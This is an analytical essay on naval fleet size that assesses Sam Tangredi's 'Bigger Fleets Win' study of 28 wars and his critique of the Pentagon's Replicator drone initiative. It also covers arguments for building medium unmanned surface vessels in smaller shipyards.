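# Fleet size and unmanned vessels: Sam J. Tangredi's "Bigger Fleets Win" and the case for unmanned fleets

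## What Tangredi's study of 28 naval wars found, and how far it can be trusted

A navy with a fixed budget can buy many ships or a smaller number of better ones. Sam J. Tangredi, a retired US Navy captain who holds the chair of future warfare studies at the US Naval War College, argued firmly for many ships in *Bigger Fleets Win*, published in January 2023 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. Tangredi (2023) looked at 28 naval wars and concluded that the larger fleet nearly always won. He was writing with a future war with China in mind. His article does not discuss unmanned vessels, but most people who want the Navy to buy them in quantity also believe that numbers matter, and see such vessels as the quickest way to get numbers. Tangredi rejects that view of unmanned vessels, for reasons he gave in a separate essay in 2024.

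China's navy, the People's Liberation Army Navy, passed the US Navy in number of ships around 2020. *Expert's warning to US Navy on China*, a CNN analysis by Lendon from January 2023, put the Chinese fleet at about 340 warships and reported a Pentagon forecast of 400 within two years. The United States had fewer than 300 and hoped for 350 crewed ships by 2045. These totals depend on which ships are counted. In *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, counted only crewed, active ships and submarines of more than 1,000 metric tons that carry missiles or torpedoes. It found 234 for China and 219 for the United States. The US Navy's official total at the time, about 290 "battle force" ships, also included supply and support vessels.

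### The claim he was answering

American officials responded to the gap by arguing that their ships were better. Robert Work, then the Navy's under secretary, was already making this case in 2012, when the fleet was stuck at about 285 ships. The Diplomat's *Quality, Quantity and Mr. Miyagi* (2012) summarized his view that speed, mobility and striking power made mere numbers "largely moot". Outside the Beltway's *Navy Chief* quotes Admiral John Richardson, who later led the Navy, as saying that "the real metric is power."

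Admiral Mike Gilday, then the Navy's top officer, took a much milder position than "numbers don't matter", the mantra that Tangredi attributes to three decades of defense decision-makers. A month before his article came out, Tangredi moderated a panel with Gilday. According to the transcript in the U.S. Navy's *CNO Speaks at Center for Maritime Strategy Panel* (2022), Gilday said he was concerned about a fleet of 290, and then put readiness first among his budget priorities, followed by modernization and then capacity.

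The article opens with an unnamed speaker calling the old saying that quantity has a quality all its own "one of the dumbest damn things I've ever heard". The speaker is almost certainly Adam Smith, the Democratic congressman who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Tangredi's footnote cites a June 2022 news story that also ran as Navy Times' *The congressional fight to scrap littoral combat ships isn't over* (2022). In it Smith, who wanted to let the Navy retire five ships of a small and trouble-prone class, asks his colleagues to "focus on quality, not just quantity". *US Navy Budget Iterations & the LCS Fleet*, an account of the same committee session, also has Smith ranking the quality of platforms above their quantity. Tangredi later uses another anonymous quotation, about a five-ship navy that beats a 500-ship navy by shutting down its computers, and his footnote cites a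 story whose headline names the same committee's chairman. Defence Connect's *Biggest fleet almost always wins* mistakenly attributed the "dumbest" remark to Tangredi, who argues the opposite.

### How he chose and coded the wars

Tangredi explains most of his method in the footnotes. He picked wars in which he judged that naval combat contributed substantially to achieving the strategic objectives, and in which "reputable historians" agree that operations at sea were a significant factor. He counts a side as victorious if it achieved the objectives it fought for. He uses technological advantage as his indicator of quality, and calls a side's technology superior if that side had a technical capability that determined success in at least one major engagement.

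On these definitions, he reports that the larger fleet won 25 of the 28 wars and that a smaller fleet with superior technology won three. The first was the Byzantine Empire's long defense against Vikings, Slavs, Turks and Arabs, which lasted until about the year 1000, when the Arabs learned to use an equivalent of Greek fire, the Byzantines' incendiary weapon. In the second, the Portuguese fought the Mamluks, the Ottomans and their regional allies in the Indian Ocean between 1500 and 1580. In the third, the British East India Company and various European states fought imperial China from about 1840 to 1900. He does not find these cases reassuring for the United States. The smaller fleet did not face a near peer, an opponent of roughly equal technology and professional skill, in any of them. Between near peers, he writes, the larger fleet won every time, barring amazing luck.

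The figure of 25 wars won by the larger fleet is too high. Tangredi counts only three exceptions among the 28 wars, but he also writes that when fleets were roughly equal, better strategy and better trained, more motivated crews decided the outcome. He later says that all the wars apart from the three exceptions were won by superior numbers or, between equal forces, by superior strategy or admiralship. The 25 must therefore include some wars between roughly equal fleets, and the text does not say how many. Neither the text nor any of the 32 footnotes defines fleet size or how close two fleets must be to count as equal.

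The scheme also has no category for a smaller fleet that won by better seamanship or generalship without better technology. Lendon dates the start of the list to the Greco-Persian Wars of about 500 BC, which the Greeks won. At Salamis, by the traditional figures, 385 Greek ships beat 1,207 Persian ones, yet the Greeks are not among the three exceptions. Perhaps Tangredi counted the forces as equal or looked to a later phase of the wars. His prose does not explain it, and the table to which he refers the reader, Table 1, is missing from the reprint on the website of his Naval Academy class, so the coding cannot be checked there. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 would raise a similar difficulty. Russia had more warships in total but kept them in three separate seas, and Japan defeated them separately. Whether Japan had the smaller fleet depends on whether one counts whole navies or only the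 ships within reach of the fighting, and the reprint does not make clear which Tangredi counted. It may be relevant that his closing claim, that no smaller and technologically superior fleet has beaten a much larger one apart from his three possible exceptions, covers only the past 1,200 years and so excludes Salamis.

The rule for choosing wars also introduces bias. If victory means achieving one's objectives, and a war enters the list because naval combat helped to achieve them, then the list will tend to contain wars in which the winner's navy was useful. Wars that the power with the bigger fleet lost on land, such as Vietnam, will tend to drop out. Uhlig (1995), in *How Navies Fight, and Why*, describes Korea and Vietnam as wars of a large navy against a foe without one, and most of the other conflicts he lists since 1945 are just as lopsided or involve very small navies. Lendon reports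 that the 28 wars extend to Cold War proxy conflicts and interventions. A large navy's success in such a war counts as a win for the bigger fleet but provides almost no evidence about what happens between equally matched navies.

Tangredi's treatment of technology is also slightly odd. He presents the Napoleonic Wars as a case of numbers beating better ships, because French warships were superior in design and construction. But he defines a technology as superior only if it decided a major engagement, and he names no engagement that French ship design decided. His cases also vary widely in length. The European exception in China covers sixty years and several wars, and the Byzantine one covers centuries, yet each counts once. Splitting them up would give more than three exceptions, though all would still be of the same kind, with a wide gap in technology between the two sides.

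### Why numbers should help

Besides the tally of wars, Tangredi gives reasons why "mass", his word for the ships, aircraft and weapons a side can bring to a fight and replace, should win at sea, and these reasons are sounder than the tally.

The first concerns surprise. Modern fleets fight with salvos, groups of missiles fired together to overwhelm a target's defenses, and the enemy may well fire first. A fleet of a hundred ships can lose ten and still strike back hard, but a fleet of twenty may not be able to. In the 1980s the US Navy expected the Soviet navy to shoot first, so it built toward 600 ships in order to keep fighting afterwards. More ships can also fire more missiles at once and from several directions, so that they arrive faster than the defenders can respond. Tangredi relies here on a Navy doctrine publication, which uses the tactician Wayne Hughes's salvo equations to derive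 the rule that a force beats one with half as many shooters firing twice as fast. A side with more ships, aircraft and sensors can also watch more of the sea, which helps it find the enemy first.

In a long war, a navy has to replace the ships it loses. American shipyards built the replacements in the Second World War. Tangredi notes that most analysts doubt the shrunken US industry could do this again, and he concludes that the replacements would have to be ships already in commission. A large enemy fleet also uses up the other side's precision missiles, of which the US Navy has few because they cost so much. But he says no navy should build ships merely to use up an enemy's missiles, since a missile is cheaper than a ship.

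In one set of CSIS wargames, China lost 52 major surface warships and the United States lost between 7 and 20, but China still had more surface warships left and could go on fighting. This supports the point that larger fleets can absorb more losses, though a fleet that can keep fighting will not necessarily win.

Readers with naval experience found this part persuasive. Gerard Roncolato, another retired captain, added a psychological argument in a letter to *Proceedings*, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Sea Power Dialogue* of May 2023. Roncolato wrote that commanders of a fleet with a few costly ships become cautious because they cannot replace their losses, and that such caution loses wars. Alessio Patalano, a professor of war and strategy at King's College London, told Lendon that the research was a good way to counter the "silly assumption" that mass does not matter at sea. Patalano stressed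 the ability to build new units after losses, and thought larger fleets tend to be more competitive places, which improves training.

Tangredi's last reason is that technological advantages are "inevitably short-lived", because the other side copies them or finds a countermeasure. This is hard to reconcile with his own exceptions, in which the Portuguese advantage lasted eighty years and the European advantage over China lasted sixty. The claim is more plausible between industrial near peers, which is the case he cares about.

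Tangredi adds that nobody knows how the newest weapons would perform against a capable enemy, and cites the Dupuy Institute, a center for the quantitative study of land warfare. Its director, Christopher Lawrence, checked the references and reported in a May 2023 blog post, also titled *Bigger Fleets Win*, that the footnotes "have gotten garbled". Footnote 24 appears twice, footnote 25 is missing, and two passages on the institute's views cite a news article in which Lawrence could find no mention of it. One of the quotations came from Lawrence's book *War by Numbers*. More seriously, Tangredi says the institute finds it difficult to validate models of future combat against past data, and Lawrence doubted ever having made such a claim. Lawrence thinks a model should be tested on the past, because one that fails there will fail on modern war too. Some of the garbling was probably a production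 error, because the Portuguese translation, Tangredi's *Frotas maiores vencem* (2023), has footnote 25 in its proper place, although it keeps the wrong references for the institute. Lawrence declined to discuss the article's thesis, and the errors do not affect the count of wars, but they do suggest that nobody checked the references closely before the article went to print.

### The Pacific war

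Tangredi's most detailed example is the war between the United States and Japan. Japan began it with some better weapons: the Zero fighter, the Long Lance torpedo, and aerial torpedoes that worked in shallow water. Each side had eight aircraft carriers, but the Americans had to divide theirs between the Atlantic and the Pacific, so Japan had more in the Pacific. During the war Japan built 18 more carriers and the United States built 144. Not counting losses, the totals were 26 and 152, a ratio of nearly six to one. The Americans countered the Japanese technologies or developed their own versions, and by the end Japan was behind in quality as well. Even the kamikazes, which Tangredi calls the most precise weapons of the war because pilots steered them to their targets, did not change the outcome.

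The total of 144 carriers includes fleet, light and escort carriers, so a small escort carrier counts as much as a fleet carrier with several times as many aircraft. The total also depends on whether one includes unfinished hulls and ships built for the Royal Navy, according to a footnote, but no reasonable recount would close the gap.

When the war began, the two carrier forces were equal in size overall, and Japan's was larger in the Pacific. American shipyards built the fleet that ended the war while it was being fought, under a 1940 law that had already authorized a much bigger navy. So the case is strong evidence for the value of being able to build and replace ships, but rather weak evidence for the value of starting with more of them. Tangredi would probably accept this, since his conclusion joins mass to "the ability to replace losses". This reading is the more worrying one for the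 United States, because China's shipbuilding capacity is 230 times as large, according to a Navy briefing slide cited by CSIS.

It also points to the most serious weakness in the inference from the 28 wars. Rich industrial states can afford large fleets, but also training, fuel, ammunition, repair yards, allies and a long war. If wealth produces both the fleet and the victory, large fleets and victories will go together even where the number of hulls contributed little. Tangredi partly concedes this when he writes that numbers, training and strategy often act together, because running a large fleet makes for more training and usually means that a country's leaders take strategy seriously. Patalano's remark about competitive fleets has the same implication. Both men offer this connection as an argument for large fleets, and it may well be how navies become good. But because the study doesn't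 compare countries of similar wealth and different fleets, its 28 cases cannot separate the effect of the ships from the effect of everything that usually comes with them. The historical pattern also doesn't cover a country that adds hulls without adding crews, training and yards.

### Battles, tonnage and allies

Counting battles instead of wars gives a different result. *Aggressive Naval Battle*, published in the same U.S. Naval Institute magazine 86 years earlier (1937), lists a hundred naval battles since 497 BC. In the 78 with reliable numbers for both sides, the winner had more ships in 35 and fewer in 44 (the article's own breakdown gives 43, which matches the total). The attacker won 80 battles out of 99.

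Tangredi also calculates that superior numbers gave an advantage of about 1.17 to 1, but the method is unsound. It divides the ratio of attackers to defenders among winners with larger fleets by the same ratio among winners with smaller fleets, which compares how often each group attacked. The calculation also counts seven successful defenders with superior numbers, while the article elsewhere counts eight, which would reduce the figure to 1.02. The raw count is more useful, although a list of well-known battles probably includes a disproportionate number of upsets.

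The two tallies can both be right. A possible reason, from the U.S. Naval Institute's 1937 article, is that a superior fleet that already controls an area has little to gain from a battle and tends to patrol, while the inferior fleet has to attempt something desperate. The larger navy can then lose a fair number of battles and still achieve its aims in the war. Nelson beat a slightly larger French fleet at the Nile in 1798, but Tangredi argues that Britain won the wider struggle at sea because it had more ships to concentrate or disperse as needed. In his best historical cases, France could not supply Canada and India in the Seven Years' War, and Napoleon could not cross the Channel. These cases fit badly with his statement that attrition is the sole goal of naval warfare, since much of what the larger fleet achieved in both came from blocking the enemy's movement by sea.

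The commonest objection to the article was that it counts hulls and ignores their size. ClearanceJobs, a website for people who work in defense, pointed out in January 2023 that the US fleet came to around 4.5 million tons and the Chinese to perhaps 2 million. Bigger ships go further and carry more. The choice of measure changes which navy is ahead:

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
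| Warships, early 2023 | about 340 | under 300 | Lendon |
| Crewed, armed ships over 1,000 metric tons | 234 | 219 | CSIS |
| Total tonnage | about 2 million | about 4.5 million | ClearanceJobs |
| Vertical launch cells for missiles | about 4,200 | about 9,900 | CSIS |
| Destroyers | 42 | 73 | CSIS |
| Nuclear submarines | 12 | 66 | CSIS |

CSIS examined the tonnage objection and found it weaker than it looks. Aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships make up about 90 percent of the difference in tonnage, and analysts disagree about how useful a carrier would be against a modern navy. If carriers would be of little use, most of the American lead disappears. In cruisers, destroyers and frigates, China could pass the United States in total tonnage in less than ten years, and on the trend at the time it would have had more launch cells by 2027. The American lead in tonnage is therefore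 a fair reason not to read too much into ship counts today, but it is less reassuring about the future.

Joe Greco, in the second of the letters in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Sea Power Dialogue*, complained that Tangredi also leaves out allied navies, including those of Japan, South Korea and Australia, and the satellites and networks that link modern forces. The complaint about networks is weaker, since Tangredi does discuss them and a near peer would have its own. The complaint about allies is a strong one. By the CSIS figures, Japan alone would add 52 large surface ships, enough to turn a deficit of 219 to 234 into a lead of 271 to 234. CSIS notes, however, that American planners cannot control whether Japan would fight.

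Even without allies, 234 ships to 219 is only a seven percent margin, and most people would call those fleets roughly equal. Tangredi himself says that strategy, training and crew quality decide wars between equal fleets. His warning fully applies only to the future he describes for the end of the decade, when on some estimates China would have 460 ships and the United States as few as 260.

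## Tangredi's case against relying on cheap autonomous systems

*Bigger Fleets Win* has one sentence on AI, in which Tangredi expects China to lead in military applications of AI "for several reasons". A footnote cites his chapter in *AI at War*, a 2021 book he edited with George Galdorisi. The sentence is part of his argument that no technology offsets an advantage in numbers for long when the opponents are near peers. If he is right about China, the United States can't count on AI to make up for a smaller fleet, though he doesn't say this explicitly.

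Fourteen months later, Tangredi (2024) addressed autonomous systems directly in *Replicate Ordnance, Not Cheap Drones*. The paper attacked Replicator, an initiative that Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, had announced in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Attritable systems are cheap enough that losing them in combat is acceptable, and autonomous systems can carry out tasks without continuous human control. Hicks's stated purpose was to overcome China's advantage in mass. Tangredi shared this concern and also used the term "mass", but he thought that small, cheap drones were the wrong kind.

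### Hype, range and firepower

Tangredi complains that Replicator is hyped, that its drones can carry out only limited missions, and that it draws resources and attention away from greater needs.

Tangredi thinks the hype created an expectation that no collection of small drones could meet. He points out that Hicks promised "systems", which she said was not a synonym for weapons, and that most of the systems described by then carried sensors. The small boats the Navy was testing in the Persian Gulf, for example, did existing surveillance work more cheaply, but they had short ranges and could not cope with rough seas. He also finds it odd to expect cheap technology to deter an opponent that makes many of the cheap parts. In *Move Fast and Scale*, a 2026 insiders' history, Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman also call American dependence on Chinese drone components "untenable",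 and they present Replicator partly as a way to build up a domestic industry.

Tangredi was only partly right that these systems would be sensors and not weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the systems the Pentagon later confirmed include reconnaissance drones but also the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it).

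His argument about range is stronger. He gives the average attack range of the "kamikaze" drones in Ukraine as seven miles, "not 700 or 1,700". He quotes an estimate from a supporter of Replicator that American forces in the western Pacific would probably operate at least 100 to 200 nautical miles from the fighting, and the nearest US territory is about 1,500 nautical miles away. A larger ship or aircraft would have to carry small drones most of the way. The alternative is bigger drones, but in 2023 nobody was producing them in anywhere near the numbers Hicks had in mind.

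The seven-mile figure comes from a July 2023 Wall Street Journal video about improvised drones hitting Russian tanks, so it applies to short-range drones. Tangredi acknowledges that other drones, such as the Iranian Shahed, fly much farther, but he says that they cost more and are fewer. That part of the essay is now out of date. Defense.info's *From Red Sea Defense to Epic Fury* describes American forces using massed, low-cost LUCAS drones, based on an Iranian design, against Iran's air defenses. A cheap drone can evidently cover a useful distance. However, Iran is not a near peer, and hitting a radar site on land is easier than sinking a moving warship.

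Range alone would not satisfy Tangredi, because he also thinks that destructive power requires size and therefore cost. A drone that matched the explosive power of a ballistic missile would have to be large, and it might cost more than some ballistic missiles. He gives this as one reason why Hamas relies mainly on missiles to strike Israel. He says the Ukrainian sea drones that sank a Russian missile boat in February 2024 also fit his argument, because each carries 320 kilograms of explosive, costs several hundred thousand dollars and is closer to a cruise missile than to a cheap drone. This description is fair, but it makes his thesis hard to refute, because any unmanned system that sinks a ship could be reclassified as something other than a small, cheap drone.

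He adds that a capable enemy can stop swarms with layers of missiles, guns, lasers, microwave weapons, jammers and decoys. But he doesn't discuss what these defenses cost, which is central to the case for attritable systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, one aim of Replicator was to make the enemy fire interceptors that cost much more than the drones they destroy. Tangredi argues against building ships as missile bait because a missile costs less than a ship, but that reasoning doesn't hold when the target is a cheap enough drone. The attacker gains less if the defender can rely on guns and jammers, which cost little to use and may be enough against slow drones.

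Tangredi says surprisingly little about the drain of resources and gives no estimate of what Replicator took from other programs. He is more concerned that a large inventory of small drones will persuade people that the need has been met. He traces this to an old belief that some new technology or concept can overturn the size advantage of an equally capable enemy. He says this "has never been true", which is also what he concluded from the 28 wars he studied. But Hicks was offering drones as a form of mass, not a substitute for it, and a history of wars between crewed fleets cannot show whether several thousand drones should count as mass. Tangredi has to base his answer on range and firepower, and he more or less accepts this when he writes that Replicator will fail unless its drones have more of both than existing systems.

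In the RAND paper *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue that large quantities of attritable systems could allow the United States to deter or defeat a major power with superior numbers. They assume that each system would cost orders of magnitude less than today's military equipment and need only be good enough to do its own part of the mission. Tangredi, by contrast, does not think a cheap drone is good enough to sink ships, which is the part of the mission that matters most to him.

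### What he grants

Tangredi is less opposed to drones than his essay's title suggests. He says Replicator's basic concept is not the problem, and that a large stock of small unmanned vehicles would be a reasonable addition to American tactical equipment. He describes two missions in which they could help deter or win a war over Taiwan.

Swarms of explosive drones in the air and on the water could help defend Taiwan's beaches by saturating the landing zones faster than Chinese defenses could engage them. They would strike beyond the reach of artillery, before the landing force reached the mines in the surf, and the aerial swarms could also obstruct low-flying Chinese aircraft supporting the troops. Building such drones for Taiwan might be the most cost-effective help the United States could give, although Taiwanese industry could probably make them just as fast. Tangredi calls this a last-ditch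 defense, since the battle would already be going badly if the invaders had come so close.

This concession is larger than he makes it sound. Stopping a landing is also the main purpose of the weapons he would rather buy, and his objection about range applies only to drones that American forces would have to bring with them, not to those already stored on Taiwan.

The other mission is communication. American forces depend on satellites to pass data over long distances, and Tangredi expects China to attack those satellites in a war. The Navy's E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft can relay some of this data, but it has too few of them. Large numbers of low-flying relay drones might be the best way to keep scattered units in touch. He also thinks drones could one day help defend Guam or Hawaii, if China's navy overtakes the American one and begins to operate from distant bases.

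### Ordnator

Tangredi's alternative is "Ordnator", a program to rapidly produce weapons that could do massive damage to any force crossing the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea. It would prioritize weapons over the ships and aircraft that carry them. He wants thousands of Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles, along with torpedoes and 10,000 sea mines able to sink or badly damage Chinese warships and landing craft. By comparison, the 2024 budget request included 27 of these missiles for the Air Force and 91 for the Navy. He believes the mines would deter an invasion better than swarms of less lethal drones, because China's leaders could not be confident of getting a fleet past the mines.

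As part of this plan, Tangredi suggests that the Orca, a very large unmanned submarine, could lay mines in times of tension or war without risking sailors. He counts this as part of Ordnator, not as a point in Replicator's favor, because the Orca was already an established Navy program. But he also quotes retired admiral James Winnefeld, who doubted that either the Orca or the mine designed for it would be available in useful numbers by 2026.

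He would pay for the weapons by cutting or delaying crewed aircraft that lack the range or protection to operate near China, as well as elaborate command and communication networks, which he expects to be among the first things lost in a war. He does not estimate what Ordnator would cost or explain how he arrived at 10,000 mines. Building an inventory of thousands of missiles from a production rate of 118 a year would take a large industrial expansion, of the kind he doubted American shipbuilders could manage. The plan would also make the existing fleet more dangerous but not larger, since missiles need something to launch them.

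Tangredi had already complained in *Bigger Fleets Win* that the Navy's stock of precision weapons was too small. He had explained his priorities a month before that article appeared, at a panel in December 2022. In the U.S. Navy transcript, he remarks that everybody wants him to mention artificial intelligence, then says that fleet design has to go back to basic questions. He argues that America needs three fleets: one stationed around the world to keep the peace, one ready to fight tonight, and one for the future. In his view, anyone who thinks the critical moment may come in 2027 should spend on munitions, small warships and readiness. Someone who expects it around 2049 should invest more in new technology, and will need the wisdom to tell which technologies "probably won't make the mark". Ordnator suits the earlier date, and Replicator, with its two-year deadline, was aimed at the same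 period.

### His view of autonomy in general

Tangredi has argued both for more military AI and against exaggerated hopes for it, sometimes within weeks. In *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, a May 2021 article, Tangredi (2021) warned that regarding AI as a game changer is dangerous, because war still involves a contest between information and deception, and commercial AI often cannot cope with false data. He wanted money spent on sensors that could handle false data and on AI rebuilt to military standards.

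In a June paper, *Algorithms of Armageddon*, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) argued for wider use of AI in American weapons. They complained that films about rogue robots had made the public fearful and that a shrill debate was delaying its introduction. They argued that combat often moves too fast for the human brain to make the right decision, and that China and Russia were investing heavily. This position is compatible with Tangredi's case against relying on cheap autonomous systems, since one can want a technology and still expect it to fail when an enemy feeds it false data. The collection *AI at War* seems to have had a similar balance. The NDU Press review (2022) found that it offers no roadmap but clearly identifies barriers.

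Tangredi goes further than many advocates of unmanned systems on the use of lethal force. Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert* reports that he believes unmanned systems will need to make lethal decisions in wartime without direct human input. His example was the Triton, a large surveillance aircraft that crews control from the United States over long-distance links. He expects a near-peer adversary to attack such links.

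Tangredi's most direct statements about unmanned ships date from 2020, when Mark Esper, then defense secretary, proposed a 500-ship navy with many more unmanned ships. In *Force Structure Perspectives*, an interview for the Center for International Maritime Security, Tangredi said that an autonomous warship able to operate "under networked battle conditions" was an unproven capability. He did not want the Navy to repeat what it had done with the littoral combat ship and the Zumwalt destroyer, when it planned whole classes of ships around capabilities that did not work as hoped. He supported experiments with large unmanned surface vessels, but said the Pentagon should first pay in full for one or two ships of a kind and test them.

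He was enthusiastic about some other unmanned systems. He wanted unmanned combat aircraft "in scores" and an attack submarine force twice as large, possibly including large unmanned submarines that could fire torpedoes and missiles. He predicted that, with the funding he expected, the only real way to reach Esper's goal of 500 ships by 2045 would be to "re-designate very small unmanned systems as ships". The remark is a joke at Esper's expense, but it also shows how comparing fleets by hull count can mislead.

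### What Replicator delivered

Replicator's two-year deadline passed in August 2025. The most specific public account of the result came that month from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had until recently directed the initiative's drone work. On the panel in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), Allen said that by the time he left, the team had delivered hundreds of drones to military units and put thousands more on contract, which were still being produced. He called this "sort of mission accomplished". According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025), the Pentagon would not give a number and spoke instead of ensuring a "successful transition" of the systems to the services. Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop that the total was in the hundreds. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact figure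 is classified. The public evidence is thin, and Allen left before the deadline, but it suggests that Replicator missed its goal by a wide margin.

Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, that they "cannot say for sure" whether it met the goal by August, and that it may have done so since. Their main defense is that the initiative was also meant to show that the Pentagon could get promising equipment from prototype into mass production, a stage at which many projects fail, by having officials settle approvals together instead of one after another. By November 2024, more than 30 companies had won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors. Tangredi had dismissed this effort as a work-around for problems the government itself had created. Hicks and Sherman would probably agree that the government created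 them, but they thought nobody would fix them without a demonstration.

The defense is partly persuasive, since the work outlived the administration that began it. Special Operations Command took over the drone effort, and in December 2025 the American commander in the Pacific said it was still active and his forces were exercising with it. Still, Hicks had announced a number and a date, and both authors would obviously benefit from a broader measure of success. Faster purchasing is valuable only if the equipment is worth having, and Tangredi disputed that it was.

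They have a better reply on resources. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. In November 2023, four months before Tangredi's essay came out, Hicks told reporters that it would complement long-range munitions, not replace them, and promised not to take money from munitions critical to the fight. She and Sherman say that the money came from accounts that were underspending. Nothing in the public record shows that the Navy got fewer antiship missiles because of Replicator. But Hicks and Sherman estimate that a July 2025 law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator bought. Spending at that level is more likely to force a choice between drones and missiles.

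Tangredi's objection about range still applies to much of what the Pentagon has disclosed. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether the systems could operate at Pacific distances and in Pacific weather, and noted that the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating. Allen's favorite success story was about an Army brigade whose commander had shown its new drones to the defense secretary in Poland. Allen also said that the initiative's most important effects would be at sea, where it helped the Navy buy unmanned surface vessels, but most details of that work are secret.

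The missed deadline weakens the case that cheap drones can add mass quickly. It does not by itself prove Tangredi right, because he argued that even a successful Replicator would produce the wrong tools. Ordnator would have met some of the same obstacles. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, and missile factories also need committed funding to expand.

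## The case for gaining numbers with unmanned vessels

Advocates of unmanned vessels share Tangredi's concern about fleet size, but they argue that American shipyards cannot build enough crewed ships in time. They say smaller yards could build unmanned vessels at a fraction of the price.

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this case most fully in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (2026). His essay, the articles by George Galdorisi, Bryan Clark and Steven Wills discussed below, and two interviews with Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, address the same question as Tangredi but don't mention him, so they shouldn't be read as replies. The letters in the May 2023 *Proceedings* did answer "Bigger Fleets Win" directly, but their main points concerned cautious commanders and missing allies.

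According to Seapower Magazine (2026), the fleet is only one ship larger than it was in 2003, although the shipbuilding budget has nearly doubled. Horowitz writes that five private yards build large Navy vessels and that nearly all American yards able to build large ships have full order books for several years. Industry produces 1.2 Virginia-class attack submarines a year against a requirement of two, and a new shipyard would take a decade or more to build. But the country also has 86 active smaller shipyards, eight yards that can build megayachts, and 60 inactive sites that once built naval or large cargo vessels. The Navy has therefore been drawing on a small part of the industry, although these counts do not show how many vessels the other yards could deliver or whether they could find the workers and engines.

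### Yacht yards and missile cells

Horowitz wants the Navy to concentrate on medium unmanned surface vessels (medium USVs), which are 45 to 190 feet long and displace up to 500 tons. He uses the Defiant as his model, a 180-foot, 240-metric-ton test vessel from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It costs about $25 million without weapons or mission systems and is small enough for a yacht yard to handle.

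Much of the saving comes from leaving out the crew. The Navy's earlier Large Unmanned Surface Vessel was supposed to have room for sailors when needed, which meant beds, kitchens, heating and cooling. Horowitz blames this requirement for much of the first vessel's $500 million price. Comparing that price with the Defiant's exaggerates the effect, since the earlier vessel was to displace 1,000 to 2,000 tons and the first ship of any class is expensive. Leaving out the crew also frees space for missiles. Horowitz says a vessel of the Defiant's size could carry eight missiles in two four-cell vertical launchers of the type destroyers use. A larger version called the Dauntless could carry four launchers, with 16 missiles.

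The vessels would work with cruisers or other large ships through Aegis, the combat system that crewed warships use to track targets and direct missiles. They would operate mostly on their own and become more autonomous as the software improved.

Horowitz expects much the same benefits from these vessels that Tangredi expects from a larger fleet: resilience to losses and the ability to attack from more directions. He borrows the executive Mike Benitez's definition of affordable mass as "the ability to replace losses as fast as they are likely to occur". That ability decided the Pacific war in Tangredi's best example. But China can build small hulls too, and has far more shipbuilding capacity. Yacht yards would help the United States replace its losses, but not necessarily outproduce China.

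Tangredi's objections to small drones mostly do not apply to this proposal. A medium USV is meant to cross an ocean by itself and could carry full-sized missiles, so it could have the range and firepower that he found lacking in Replicator. Horowitz also shares Tangredi's worry about ammunition and supports a plan to buy about 4,500 low-cost missiles by 2031 for $1.6 billion, or under $400,000 each. The two plans are partly complementary, because Tangredi's Ordnator lacks new ships to launch its missiles and Horowitz's vessels would be of little use as missile carriers without a larger stock of missiles.

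Tangredi's 2020 warning against planning whole classes of unproven autonomous warships is harder to answer. Horowitz accepts that the prototypes have not yet been shown to be reliable under jamming, loss of GPS and cyberattack. He would start the vessels in less dangerous waters and extend their use as they proved reliable. This is sensible, but the vessels might then not be ready for a war with China by 2027, the year he uses to show how urgent the problem is.

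### What the Navy has ordered

The Navy has changed its plans repeatedly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), the Navy merged separate programs for large and medium vessels into the Modular Attack Surface Craft program in 2025. In March 2026 it replaced that program with a "marketplace" for medium USVs, in which companies that have already developed vessels compete for production contracts by demonstrating them at sea. Navy Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026) reported some consternation among firms that had invested in the canceled program.

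Rebecca Gassler, who buys the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems, defended the change at an April hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). She said the old program would have spent another 12 to 18 months on prototypes, and that the new approach would get vessels to the fleet at least a year sooner. She also said the main constraint was now the Navy's ability to adopt new technology rather than engineering. If she is right, spare capacity in yacht yards will not produce a larger fleet unless the Navy also stops changing its plans.

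The first large order came in September. The Navy is buying 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic Technologies, according to Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). The Navy expects the first vessel before the end of September 2027. Four other companies completed the sea tests but won no contract. Seapower Magazine's *Saronic Awarded Production Contract for Marauder Under U.S. Navy's MUSV Marketplace* (2026) reported that Saronic will supply the 180-foot Marauder under a fixed-price contract. Huntington Ingalls already builds aircraft carriers and destroyers, so the order only partly depends on new suppliers.

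If each of the 30 vessels carried eight missiles, together they would add 240 launch cells, the same number as two and a half destroyers, for about $1.2 billion. But nobody has said publicly how many missiles they will carry. The Navy is buying fairly plain vessels and will separately buy payloads in standard shipping containers, which could hold sensors, communications relays, supplies or weapons. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the director of surface warfare, told the senators that he planned about $1.5 billion for these payloads but had only one specific requirement so far, from the US Pacific Fleet.

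Senator Tim Kaine pointed out that the Navy had already tried interchangeable equipment on the littoral combat ship and run into trouble. Trinque answered that the Navy had combined new ships, new systems and a new kind of modularity in that project, and that it "collapsed under its own weight". The plan this time is for suppliers to fit existing systems into containers with standard connections for power, cooling water and data. That removes some of the risk, although the vessel carrying the container is still new.

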